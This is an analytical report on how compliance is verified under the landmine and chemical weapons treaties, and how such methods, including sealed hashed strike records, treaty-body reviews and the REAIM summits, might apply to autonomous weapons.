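More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the Monitor's 2025 edition. The Monitor's staff read governments' reports and statements, collect media reports and photographs, and get information from officials and mine-clearance groups. The editorial team works from January to October, then a committee of five NGOs reviews the text with the team's leaders and the coalition's staff. The annual report comes out around the time the parties meet. The Monitor asks governments to send corrections, and it revises its own figures. In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) released preliminary casualty data for 40 countries and warned that the numbers would change. By November, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) had reported at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

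Much of the checking consists of comparing the figures that states report. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 mines for training in 2023 and said it used 2,304 of them in 2024. That should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121. The Monitor pointed out that Sri Lanka may have acquired mines without reporting it. Bangladesh keeps 12,050 mines for training and last reported using any in 2013. The ICBL argues that mines a state holds for years without using them could amount to a stockpile, which the treaty forbids. The Monitor and the ICBL could raise these questions without visiting either country, but someone would have to count the mines to answer them.

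Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors paid for the Monitor's 2025 work. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, restricted its money to subjects such as casualties, clearance and help for victims. The Monitor still reported that American deliveries to Ukraine were the first transfer of antipersonnel mines between states that it had proved since 1999. Its independence is also limited because the ICBL campaigns for the treaty whose members it monitors, and some of the report's reviewers help to write it.

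The Monitor has also contradicted a government that many of its donors support. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) considers Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty unlawful, and a United Nations news report on the same edition mentions signs that Ukraine used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. The number of mines is unclear, as is common when monitoring is done from a distance.

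The Monitor has changed the public record. It used to estimate that China had 110 million antipersonnel mines, by far the largest stockpile in the world. In 2014 China told the Monitor that it had fewer than five million. China's reply to an NGO is notable because China is outside the treaty and had no obligation to report. But the Monitor does not know how China arrived at the figure. China may, for instance, have counted a container of scatterable mines as one item, so the Monitor should not be credited with removing 105 million mines.

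Yemen is a better example of pressure on a state party. In 2013 campaigners publicised evidence that government troops had laid mines near Sanaa two years earlier. That November the prime minister's office acknowledged to the ICBL that a violation of the treaty had occurred. The president whose troops had laid the mines had lost power by then, which must have made the admission easier.

Some NGOs also specialise. Mine Action Review (2025), a project of Norwegian People's Aid, scores the parties on surveying and clearing mined land, using their Article 7 reports, requests for more time and statements at meetings. Like the Monitor, it depends heavily on governments having committed to figures that others can check.

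### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has 193 member states and a permanent staff of inspectors. Members must declare any chemical weapons they have and the plants that made them. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site and watch the weapons being destroyed.

Companies have duties too, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. The treaty sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules, from warfare agents with almost no peaceful use to substances that industry makes in large quantities. The OPCW also lists separate rules for other chemical plants. Firms that handle enough of these chemicals must admit inspectors and report figures to their government, which forwards them to the OPCW in The Hague. An agenda from July 2025 had a separate item on the "timely submission"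 of industry declarations, which suggests that some governments file late (OPCW (2025)).

NGOs have a much smaller role under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the landmine treaty. They can attend the annual conference if the members approve them, but they take no part in inspections, though they can still supply evidence from outside. When fact-finders from the OPCW, the convention's implementing body, could not reach attack sites during the war in Syria, local groups gave them samples and the names of witnesses.

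Syria also shows the limits of checking a state's own declaration. Inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that the country declared (OPCW (2026)). But in May 2026 a team searched undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW had doubted its declaration for years. The search succeeded after the Assad government had fallen and with the backing of the new authorities. Even then, inspectors had to wait until January 2026 to see undeclared items at one military base, because nobody could guarantee the team's safety in 2025 (OPCW (2026)).

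The treaty lets any member that suspects another of hiding something demand a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The suspected state cannot refuse, and it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

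OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. No state had asked for an investigation under the treaty's formal procedure for alleged use either. Members have preferred missions arranged case by case, in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discussed using the challenge inspection procedure after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, and called it "uncharted territory".

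Governments have rarely explained their reluctance to request inspections, though some of it is easy to understand. An inspection that finds nothing helps the suspect, and a state that accuses others invites an inspection of its own factories. The inspectors cannot make up for this reluctance, because the OPCW's secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as the organisation reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Many members have also not made the practical arrangements that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. As of May 2025, 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies a team could use.

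A state that violates a treaty can lose rights in the body that oversees it. In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, after investigators had concluded that its air force used chemical weapons. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council restored these rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a draft with 67 sponsors. Over those five years the suspension did not get Syria to complete its declaration, and the change of government did far more towards that goal.

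### Why software is harder to check

A treaty banning all armed drones would be fairly easy to verify, because an inspector can see whether an aircraft has room for a crew. But few governments want such a treaty, and the likely rules would depend on what a drone's software does. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting a permitted weapon to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". The two physicists wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of researchers who favour a ban.

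Inspecting a drone shows only what software it carries at the time. A technician can install another version the next day and put the old one back before the next visit. Destroying a chemical plant takes months and rebuilding it takes longer, so an inspection of a plant stays informative for some time, while a software inspection may be out of date within minutes. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option at all, and thought no army would accept the intrusion involved.

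They were more hopeful about detecting development, because powerful autonomous weapons would need a lot of testing in autonomous mode, which a state would find hard to hide. This is probably still true of a swarm designed to attack warships. It is less convincing for a small drone that needs to recognise a tank during the last kilometre of its flight, since a developer can train and test much of that software on recorded video. Proposals to verify limits on the most advanced civilian AI often start from the huge data centres where companies train it, but inspectors would have no comparable site to check for software small enough to run on a drone.

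Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add two difficulties that come from machine learning. A model's performance can drift after an army fields it, and even experts may not be able to tell why it picked a target. Their example is a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. A state could therefore honestly declare that its weapon met a standard in tests and still be wrong about how it behaves in war.

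They also note that a loitering munition may move between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Their answer is to stop sorting weapons by how autonomous they are. A military system would get extra oversight if it meets two criteria:

- It needs machine learning to function, and the learning brings specific risks, such as misidentified targets or worse performance in unfamiliar places.
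- It uses that capability to decide or advise on lethal force, with or without human oversight.

This would make one part of verification much easier, because inspectors would only have to prove that a drone contained a learned targeting model, not which mode it was in on a particular night. But it would also bring many more systems under the rules. The second criterion includes software that suggests targets to a commander, which falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. States that already resist rules for the narrower class would be unlikely to welcome this. The older Harpy, which does not use machine learning, would not be subject to the extra oversight.

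### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

If nobody can show that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, an alternative is to show afterwards that a person was in control of a particular strike. Gubrud and Altmann sketched a way to do this without giving military data to outsiders:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
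2. The army keeps the section of this recording that covers the choice of target and the order to attack.
3. A device on the console computes a hash of that section, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It stores the hash with the time of the order.
4. The console sends the hash and time to a second device on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired.
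5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the devices and copy the hashes.
6. If another state disputes a strike, the organisation asks the army for the recording and computes the hash again.

The paper calls the devices "glass boxes" because everyone would know how their hardware and software worked. In the last step, the organisation checks whether *H*(*R′*) = *H*(*R*), where *H* is the hash function, *R* is the original recording and *R′* is the one the army hands over later. The organisation already holds *H*(*R*). It also checks that the order came before the shot. A hash does not reveal the recording, so a spy who stole the organisation's whole database would have only "strings of gibberish".

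The scheme is good at exposing tampering after a recording has been hashed. It does less to detect a recording that was false from the start, because a hash of a staged video is as valid as a hash of a real one. Its designers concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave the command. They suggest making the weapon work only with physical keys, which each operator and commander would have to guard.

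The 2013 paper did not deal with jamming. The weapon gets its copy of the hash over the radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the copy never arrives, and the weapon's log looks the same as after an autonomous attack. Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming, so the records would be least conclusive in the disputes that are most likely to arise.

The scheme was also designed for a stricter treaty than the one under discussion in Geneva. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a human decision for every strike, except for supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells. The two-tier approach would keep many autonomous weapons legal within limits. A sealed record could still help, but it would have to contain the settings at activation, such as the types of target, the area and the time after which the weapon must stop. This may be easier, since the console can seal those settings before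 launch, while the radio link still works.

### Declarations, weapon reviews and expert panels

Other proposals require less technology. Gubrud and Altmann wanted each party to declare the weapons it would destroy and the programmes it would end, and to register all its remotely operated weapons. National laws would punish violations and oblige soldiers and citizens to report them. Their later paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make or store such systems. Gubrud and Altmann expected these measures, together with national intelligence, to deter cheating because its military benefits were "uncertain and hypothetical". Several years of drone warfare in Ukraine have since made those benefits much less hypothetical.

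A duty to report incidents could work well where armies have their own reasons to learn from failures, such as when a drone attacks its own side's vehicles. Soldiers are less likely to report a malfunction that might bring a war crimes charge, so the duty would need some protection for those who report one.

Governments accept weapon reviews more readily than any other check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The state does this itself and need not publish the result or even say that it held a review. Argentina, the Netherlands and Switzerland have submitted papers to the GGE on strengthening reviews, largely by having states exchange information on how they conduct them.

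Outsiders who know a state's review procedure still cannot tell whether a given drone passed. A government could publish the date of the review, the software version its lawyers examined and the conditions they attached, such as a ban on using the weapon in towns, without revealing how the weapon works. The version number would be especially valuable, because a review of version 3 is little evidence that version 4 is lawful if the update changed how the weapon recognises targets. States would have to agree which updates require a new review. Lawyers could not keep up if every small correction required one, but if no update did, a state could have a harmless version approved and then field a different one.

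Someone would have to judge such disclosures. Gubrud and Altmann gave this task to the staff of their proposed treaty organisation, who would build up expertise on autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved throughout, as the rules are written and applied, and complain that defence officials wrote the early ones with little scientific advice. Since 2006, parties to the CCW have been able to consult a pool of experts about their obligations. A panel that could question governments would be more useful but harder to agree on. It would also be hard to staff, because many of the people who understand current military AI work for the armed forces or companies whose weapons the panel would examine.

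### One disputed strike

Suppose two neighbours, Northland and Southland, have joined a treaty that requires a person to approve every strike on a vehicle. One night a Northland drone destroys a lorry on a road in Southland and kills five farm workers. Southland says the drone lost its radio link and chose the lorry itself. Northland says a pilot mistook the lorry for an ammunition truck. Both explanations are possible because this model of drone can operate under a pilot's control or select targets on its own.

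In its explanation, Northland admits a terrible mistake and perhaps a violation of IHL. But if the explanation is true, Northland has complied with this treaty, so a state in this position has a motive to blame a pilot.

| Way of checking | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence | Where the inquiry stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | A written answer and the army's logs | Northland | At a denial |
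| NGO monitor | Wreckage, videos, witnesses, sales brochures | Southland, residents, the manufacturer | At the mode the drone was in |
| Inspectorate | The logs and the software | Northland's army | At computers the inspectors may not read |
| Sealed records | The recording and its hash | The army has the recording, the treaty organisation the hash | At a missing recording, or at what the pilot understood |

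Under rules like those for landmines, Southland would send a request through the UN, and within four weeks Northland would repeat its account. The parties could vote to send experts. The experts would find a burnt lorry and pieces of a drone and could confirm the time and place, which nobody disputes. Northland's annual report might list the drone model but would not cover what happened that night.

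NGO researchers could match the fragments to a model, find a brochure that advertises automatic targeting and collect videos of similar strikes. If residents noticed that their phones and navigation failed at the time, that would suggest jamming and support Southland's case. A pattern over twenty strikes would be better evidence than any single strike. It would still not prove who or what chose this lorry, but the publicity might push Northland's parliament or courts to ask for the logs. The families could also complain to a human rights committee.

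An inspectorate with the OPCW's powers could demand entry to a drone base and would get in within 108 hours, but that would give the army plenty of time to install different software. The chemical weapons rules also allow the host to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection. These measures do little to hinder a search for nerve agent, but they would deny inspectors of autonomous weapons the evidence they came for. Those inspectors would need a right to see particular logs, and the army would need a duty to keep them.

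With sealed records, the treaty organisation would already hold a hash from the console. Suppose the hash is timestamped 22:14:07, and the drone's device recorded the attack at 22:14:31. Northland hands over a recording that matches the hash and shows a pilot selecting the lorry. Southland's accusation then looks wrong, although the pilot may have looked at a blurred image for two seconds and trusted the computer's label. If there is no hash for that night, or Northland says a fire destroyed the recording, the inquiry cannot reach an answer. The treaty could provide that a missing record counts against the state that should have kept it. That rule would help Southland more than any other part of the scheme, and armies would probably resist it the most.

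### Automated Decision Research as a partial monitor

Gubrud and Altmann recommended an NGO body modelled on the Landmine Monitor to monitor compliance and fill gaps in official reporting. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, already does a small part of this work. It tracks states' positions on a treaty and publishes information on weapons systems.

So far, Automated Decision Research mainly monitors what governments say. By the last morning of the GGE's September 2026 session, for example, it had recorded national statements from 53 states, of which only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. These records will have some use if states agree on a treaty. A government that told the GGE in 2026 that its weapons always have a human operator can expect someone to quote that statement if its drones operate without one.

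Automated Decision Research would need to do much more to become a compliance monitor. The Landmine Monitor can check Sri Lanka's arithmetic because the landmine treaty obliges Sri Lanka to publish numbers, but no treaty obliges anyone to publish the software version of a drone. Mine researchers can also identify most mines from a photograph of the casing, whereas Automated Decision Research would need contacts near the front who can get hold of a wrecked drone and people who can recover and read its memory. It would face the same doubts about independence as the ICBL because it belongs to a campaign. The ICBL's experience suggests that publishing sources and correcting errors can overcome much of that doubt, though it took many annual editions.

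### The secrecy objection

Armies have good reasons not to show outsiders their targeting software. An enemy who knows which features a drone looks for can paint, cover or heat a vehicle so that the drone ignores it. Recordings of strikes reveal how well the sensors work and what the commanders knew. A state might also accuse another of violations just to obtain this material, especially during a war.

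Gubrud and Altmann's scheme partly addresses this. The treaty organisation would normally hold only hashes of the recordings, and a state would release a recording only when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal strike. It could then disclose selected details to the organisation and withhold the rest. Gubrud and Altmann add that the records would protect states that obey the rules, since a government could use them to disprove a false accusation. This would mainly benefit governments that expect their opponents to believe the organisation.

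The chemical weapons treaty is a partly encouraging precedent, because chemical companies also have secrets and have admitted inspectors for decades under confidentiality rules. But the military risk is more than financial, since an army that reveals how its drones recognise a tank may make them useless in the middle of a war. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting a state withhold a recording for a year or two, provided the organisation already had the hash. The software would have changed by then. However, the families of the dead would have to wait for the evidence, as would any state that wanted the strikes to stop.

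States could also do without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on blinding lasers and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect have no compliance measures, and that states regularly respect them, but few armies had much use for either weapon. With autonomous drones, a party that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too. Negotiators who could not agree on inspections might still agree that each army must keep its own strike records for a fixed number of years. Keeping these records would reveal nothing to an enemy, and a later inquiry, perhaps by the state's own courts, could examine them.

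## What human rights treaty bodies can do

The independent experts on the UN's human rights committees can question a government about its autonomous weapons without a new treaty. They cannot inspect a weapon or force a government to give it up. The Human Rights Committee took a position on autonomous weapons in 2018, but neither it nor any other committee appears to have publicly pressed a particular state about them.

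The UN has ten human rights treaty bodies, and each can act only under the treaty that created it (Alston 2024). The Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 174 parties in 2024, 46 more than the CCW has now. States elect its 18 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

All five states that voted against negotiations in October 2026, including Russia and the United States, belong to the Covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, so the Committee cannot review China. The Covenant is harder to leave than the landmine treaty because it has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN continued to treat it as a party.

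### The reporting cycle

The Committee reviews each party in turn:

1. The state reports on how it applies the Covenant. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the Committee sends its questions first and the state's answers serve as the report.
2. NGOs send parallel reports, which dispute the state's account or add to it. They usually do this once before the Committee chooses its questions and again before the dialogue.
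3. A small task force of members adopts the list of issues, which contains those questions.
4. A government delegation answers the members in public. NGOs can brief members beforehand but do not speak in the dialogue itself.
5. The Committee adopts concluding observations, with criticisms and recommendations.
6. It selects a few recommendations for faster follow-up, and one of its members assesses what the state has done about them.

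American drone strikes are the closest precedent for autonomous weapons. In January 2013, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a human rights institute at Columbia Law School filed *United States' Compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2013), which described the American programme of targeted killings and suggested questions for the Committee to ask. Committee members were to draw up their list of issues two months later. The review, planned for October 2013, took place in March 2014. Common Dreams (2014) reported that the Committee afterwards told the United States to "revisit its position regarding legal justifications for the use of deadly force" by drones.

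In its 2018 guidance on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee cited the paragraph containing that finding in two footnotes. One supports the view that a state has duties towards people abroad whose lives its military operations foreseeably affect. The other supports a call for states to disclose how they choose targets. A criticism of one country therefore became part of the guidance for all parties to the treaty. The ACLU does not deserve all the credit, since drone strikes were in the news and Committee members might well have raised them anyway.

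American policy changed much less. When the Committee reviewed the United States again in October 2023, more than a dozen organisations made a joint submission that covered lethal force outside armed conflict. They included CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. The Committee raised the strikes again. Just Security noted that the public version of the president's policy on them did not mention the country's human rights obligations.

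NGOs have a more secure place here than in the CCW, where they speak only by custom. No state can stop the Committee from reading a parallel report or veto the Committee's findings. The Covenant allows members to decide by majority vote, though they usually seek consensus.

### General Comment 36

A general comment is the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of part of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, addressed to all parties. In October 2018 the Committee adopted its comment on Article 6, the right to life, which the UN issued as *General comment No. 36* (2019). In a paragraph on new weapons, the Committee writes that states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". It adds that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible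 for their use. It concludes that, in peacetime as in war, states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation unless "it has been established" that using them would comply with Article 6 and the rest of international law.

This falls short of a ban. It usefully puts the burden on the government that wants the weapon, but it does not specify who must establish that the weapon is lawful or on what evidence. So a defence ministry could answer that its own lawyers had approved the weapon.

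The paragraph may matter most for states outside Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires weapon reviews. The Committee cites that requirement in a footnote, but it derives the duty to consider a weapon's effects from the Covenant. The United States and Türkiye have joined the Covenant but not the protocol, so the Committee could ask them how they meet this duty.

The drafting went differently from that in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). At a meeting in July 2016, members put the last sentence of the draft paragraph in square brackets because they had not agreed on it, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016). Yuval Shany, one of the two members responsible for the draft, had also added a reference to peacetime. Days before the meeting, police in Dallas had used a robot to deliver the bomb that killed a man who had shot five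 officers. The case showed that police might use military-style machines too, although the robot was not an autonomous weapon.

States, organisations and individuals could comment on the draft, but the experts decided the text. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018) records that they adopted the weapons paragraph in April 2018. At that meeting the chair, Yuji Iwasawa, warned colleagues to describe the law as it was rather than as it should be, and not to introduce new obligations for states.

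Iwasawa's warning reflects the limits of a general comment, which is an authoritative interpretation of a binding treaty but is not itself binding. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, although it was not obliged to follow it. National courts differ in how seriously they take these comments. The Committee also words the sentence on autonomous weapons more weakly than much of the surrounding text, using "should" where it uses "must" for duties such as investigating suspected unlawful killings in war. The only authority it cites for the sentence is the 2013 report by the special rapporteur Christof Heyns, who was himself making recommendations.

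### Police and border forces

The law of armed conflict generally allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants who pose no threat at that moment. Human rights law, as the Committee reads it, allows police to kill intentionally only when this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, so they may not shoot an escaping prisoner who endangers nobody.

Suppose a border force installs a gun that fires at anyone carrying a rifle who crosses a fence. In a war, that target profile might sometimes pick out combatants. In peacetime, the system would have to establish that the person was about to kill or seriously injure someone and that nothing milder would prevent it. Detecting a rifle cannot establish this, since the person may be a hunter.

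The guidance also covers weapons that are not meant to kill, which some states would exclude from the CCW talks by insisting on the word "lethal". The UN Human Rights Committee wants strict independent testing of Tasers and rubber bullets, and would let only trained officers use them. It has not said whether an officer who only switches on a drone that picks its own targets would meet that condition.

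Autonomous weapons could also threaten other rights. In Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that the mere threat of these weapons could frighten people away from protests. She adds that developers would probably need mass surveillance to train and test the systems, which would violate the right to privacy long before the weapons were used. The surveillance argument seems right for systems that must recognise particular people or suspicious behaviour, but it is less convincing for systems that only detect tanks.

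The Covenant applies to manufacturers only through governments. States must take measures to control companies on their territory whose activities directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad. The Committee could therefore ask an exporting state about a drone maker's sales, even if that state never used the drones itself.

### A complaint from the families

An optional protocol to the Covenant lets individuals complain to the Committee, but only against states that have joined the protocol. Russia has joined, but the United States, Israel, India and the United Kingdom have not. Complainants must normally go through the national courts first. In the period covered by its 2022 annual report, the UN Human Rights Committee registered 211 complaints and issued 35 requests for interim measures, which ask a state to avoid irreparable harm while a case is pending.

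In the disputed strike described earlier, a Northland drone killed five farm workers in Southland, and nobody could prove whether a pilot or the software had chosen their lorry. If Northland had joined the optional protocol, the families could complain to the Committee without proving which it was. The Committee would ask whether the killings were arbitrary, and an attack without proper precautions can be arbitrary whether a person or software picked the target.

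The families would have two further claims. First, Northland must investigate a suspected violation of the right to life, even in war. Second, a state that does not tell relatives how someone died may violate the relatives' own right not to suffer inhuman treatment. These claims concern what Northland did after the strike, so they are easier to prove than claims about the drone.

Northland could still refuse to hand over its logs. In *Bleier v. Uruguay* (1982), a case about a man who disappeared in custody, the Committee held that the burden of proof cannot rest on the complainant alone, because often only the state has the relevant information. The Committee can therefore accept a credible account that the state does not properly answer. This resembles the rule proposed for sealed strike records, that a missing record should count against the army that should have kept it. But the Committee's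 decision would not be binding, and it might come years after the strike. It would also establish little about autonomy, because the families could win without proving it.

### Missing cases, slow reviews and disputed wars

The committees have no public case on autonomous weapons, but this does not mean they have rejected the subject. Members depend heavily on what others bring them, and the NGOs that know most about these weapons have concentrated on the CCW. When journalists reported in 2024 that Israel used an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets, Ben Saul, the special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, said that many strikes would be war crimes if the reports were true (Dawn). Saul is not a member of a treaty body, and Lavender falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because it suggests targets to people.

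Slow reviews are another obstacle. The Committee works to an eight-year cycle, one of its members told a press conference held by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2023), but it does not always meet that schedule. In *2022 Overview of the State reviews*, Ravindra and Wesarat (2023) counted 17 reviews in 2022. At that pace, the Committee would need about ten years to review all 174 parties. Governments can also ask for a delay, as Haiti did in 2023 because of its humanitarian crisis.

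In March 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee adopted its written questions for the October 2023 review of the United States (*List of issues prior to submission of the 5th periodic report*, 2019). An army can introduce several generations of drone software in four and a half years. Committee members can raise newer subjects in the dialogue, but a delegation without notice can easily say it will reply later.

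Some governments also deny that the Covenant applies to the conduct in question. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant covers only people on American territory. Israel disputes that it applies in the occupied Palestinian territory. Its military sent representatives to the 2022 dialogue, where the Committee's chair regretted that Israel's position had affected some of the answers (UN Geneva (2022)). In 2024 the Committee on the Rights of the Child regretted in its findings that it had received so little information because Israel argued that the committee's treaty was not designed for armed conflict.

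The Human Rights Committee rejects these arguments. It holds that the Covenant continues to apply in war, alongside international humanitarian law (IHL), and that killing in accordance with IHL is generally not arbitrary. This position is moderate because it does not require soldiers to behave like police on a battlefield. But it means that in wartime cases the Committee often has to decide the same questions about distinction and precaution as a military court, without a court's power to obtain evidence.

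The Human Rights Committee has no inspectors and no right to see classified files. Its General Comment 36 says states should "in general" disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets. An army might publish its legal basis and approval procedure, but it probably wouldn't publish its target profiles.

A parallel report costs an NGO little. Committee members could use it to ask a government narrow questions, such as whether it had reviewed a named weapon, who could stop the weapon after launch, and whether police may use it. If the government refused to answer, the refusal would go into a public record that other states, courts and journalists could cite, much like the figures that governments publish under the landmine treaty. Border and police systems would make the best first cases, because the government could not rely on the law of war.

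### The Human Rights Council and Volker Türk

Unlike the Human Rights Committee, with which it is easily confused, the Human Rights Council is a political body of 47 states, elected by the General Assembly, whose members act on instructions from their capitals. The Council held the first multilateral debate on autonomous weapons in May 2013, and Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted almost two dozen states that spoke. The discussion soon moved to the CCW and shifted towards IHL.

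The Council returned to the subject on 7 October 2022 with resolution 51/22, on the human rights implications of new military technologies. Panama and Austria led the resolution, according to QUNO, the Quaker office at the UN. QUNO welcomed a paragraph on the responsibilities of companies. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 says it took part in the negotiations. States adopted the resolution without a vote and asked the Council's Advisory Committee, a group of experts who do research for it, to prepare a study.

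The Advisory Committee invited outside contributions. Privacy International's *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies* argues that the line between military and civilian technology is increasingly blurred, and gives facial recognition as an example. In February 2025, more than two years after the resolution, the experts were still discussing a revised draft of the study (Third World Network). Treaty bodies can draw on such a study for their questions, but neither the Council nor its advisers can use it to bind a state.

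Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, heads the office that supports the Council and the treaty bodies. On 13 November 2026, three days before the CCW Review Conference opened, he called on states to "urgently agree on binding international rules", as Løvold reported. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) describes the two bans he wanted. They nearly match the ICRC's 2021 recommendations to ban weapons that target people and weapons that users cannot fully understand and predict.

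Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, supported the bans, but he had no vote in Geneva. Eight days later, the CCW parties adopted a mandate that mentioned neither the bans nor human rights law.

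## Forums and voluntary commitments that include companies

The Human Rights Committee can reach a drone maker only through the company's home government, and weapons treaties work in much the same way. Companies take part in some newer forums on military AI, especially the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but only governments endorse the results. Two other arrangements bind companies more directly: the terms a company writes into its own contracts, and an association for private security firms in which companies, governments and NGOs share the board.

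### Why the builders are mostly absent from treaty talks

A treaty binds the states that join it, so diplomats negotiate with one another and leave each government to deal with its own manufacturers. A company cannot take part in the CCW in its own name, although an engineer can attend in a national delegation or speak at a side event.

Delegates and firms probably both have reasons to keep it that way. Delegates may suspect that a firm will argue for whatever it sells. A firm that takes a public position on autonomous weapons risks annoying its own engineers or the armed forces that buy from it, and gets little in return while no treaty is expected soon.

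The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not cover defence. Austria wanted it to, but other governments did not agree. Austria's ambassador to the Council, Aloisia Wörgetter, recalled this at a public panel in May 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

The same panel gives some idea of what diplomats miss. Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German company that develops military AI and drones, argued that an autonomous weapon carries out a limited task that a commander has delegated, much as a human subordinate would. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, thought this too simple. Kaspersen said that a commander's intent is hard to translate for a machine, and that armies now buy systems assembled from pre-trained modules. This complicates weapon reviews,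 because an army's lawyers may have to assess a component whose training data belongs to one of the supplier's own suppliers.

Companies have taken part in arms control talks before. In September 1989, while diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, Australia brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra, and the industry came to accept factory inspections. But chemical companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons and wanted to avoid blame for them, whereas a company whose main product is an autonomous drone has no such motive.

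### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to bring in companies, researchers and NGOs. The Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman called it "an incubator for ideas" that would complement formal talks at the UN (Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024)).

Governments keep control of the text of REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the document from the 2026 summit in A Coruña. It describes REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative", and the list of endorsers in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) contains only states. Four of the document's 28 paragraphs deal with industry, academia and civil society. In these, governments commit to supporting joint research and telling their own industries about REAIM's principles. They also invite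 companies to deal early with design problems, such as how a system presents information to its operator, but companies have made no commitment to do so.

Some other paragraphs would be useful if armies followed them. States are to keep audit trails throughout a system's life and set up ways to report incidents, which would produce the kind of evidence an inquiry into a disputed strike would need. However, states need only "consider" measures on "digital forensics", and nobody checks whether they have done so.

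| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, is the source of the figures for the first two summits. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and Spain's list has since grown to 45.

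Several things changed between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, so it is hard to say which contributed most to the drop in signatures. Waldersee (2026) reported from A Coruña for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even if they were not legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries move ahead. RSIS adds that organisers had planned the summit for 2025 and lost momentum because of the delay.

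If Afina is right, a voluntary text like REAIM's can keep its supporters only by staying vague, and better diplomatic relations would not change that. States readily signed general principles in 2023 but became more reluctant as the documents moved towards what armies should do in practice.

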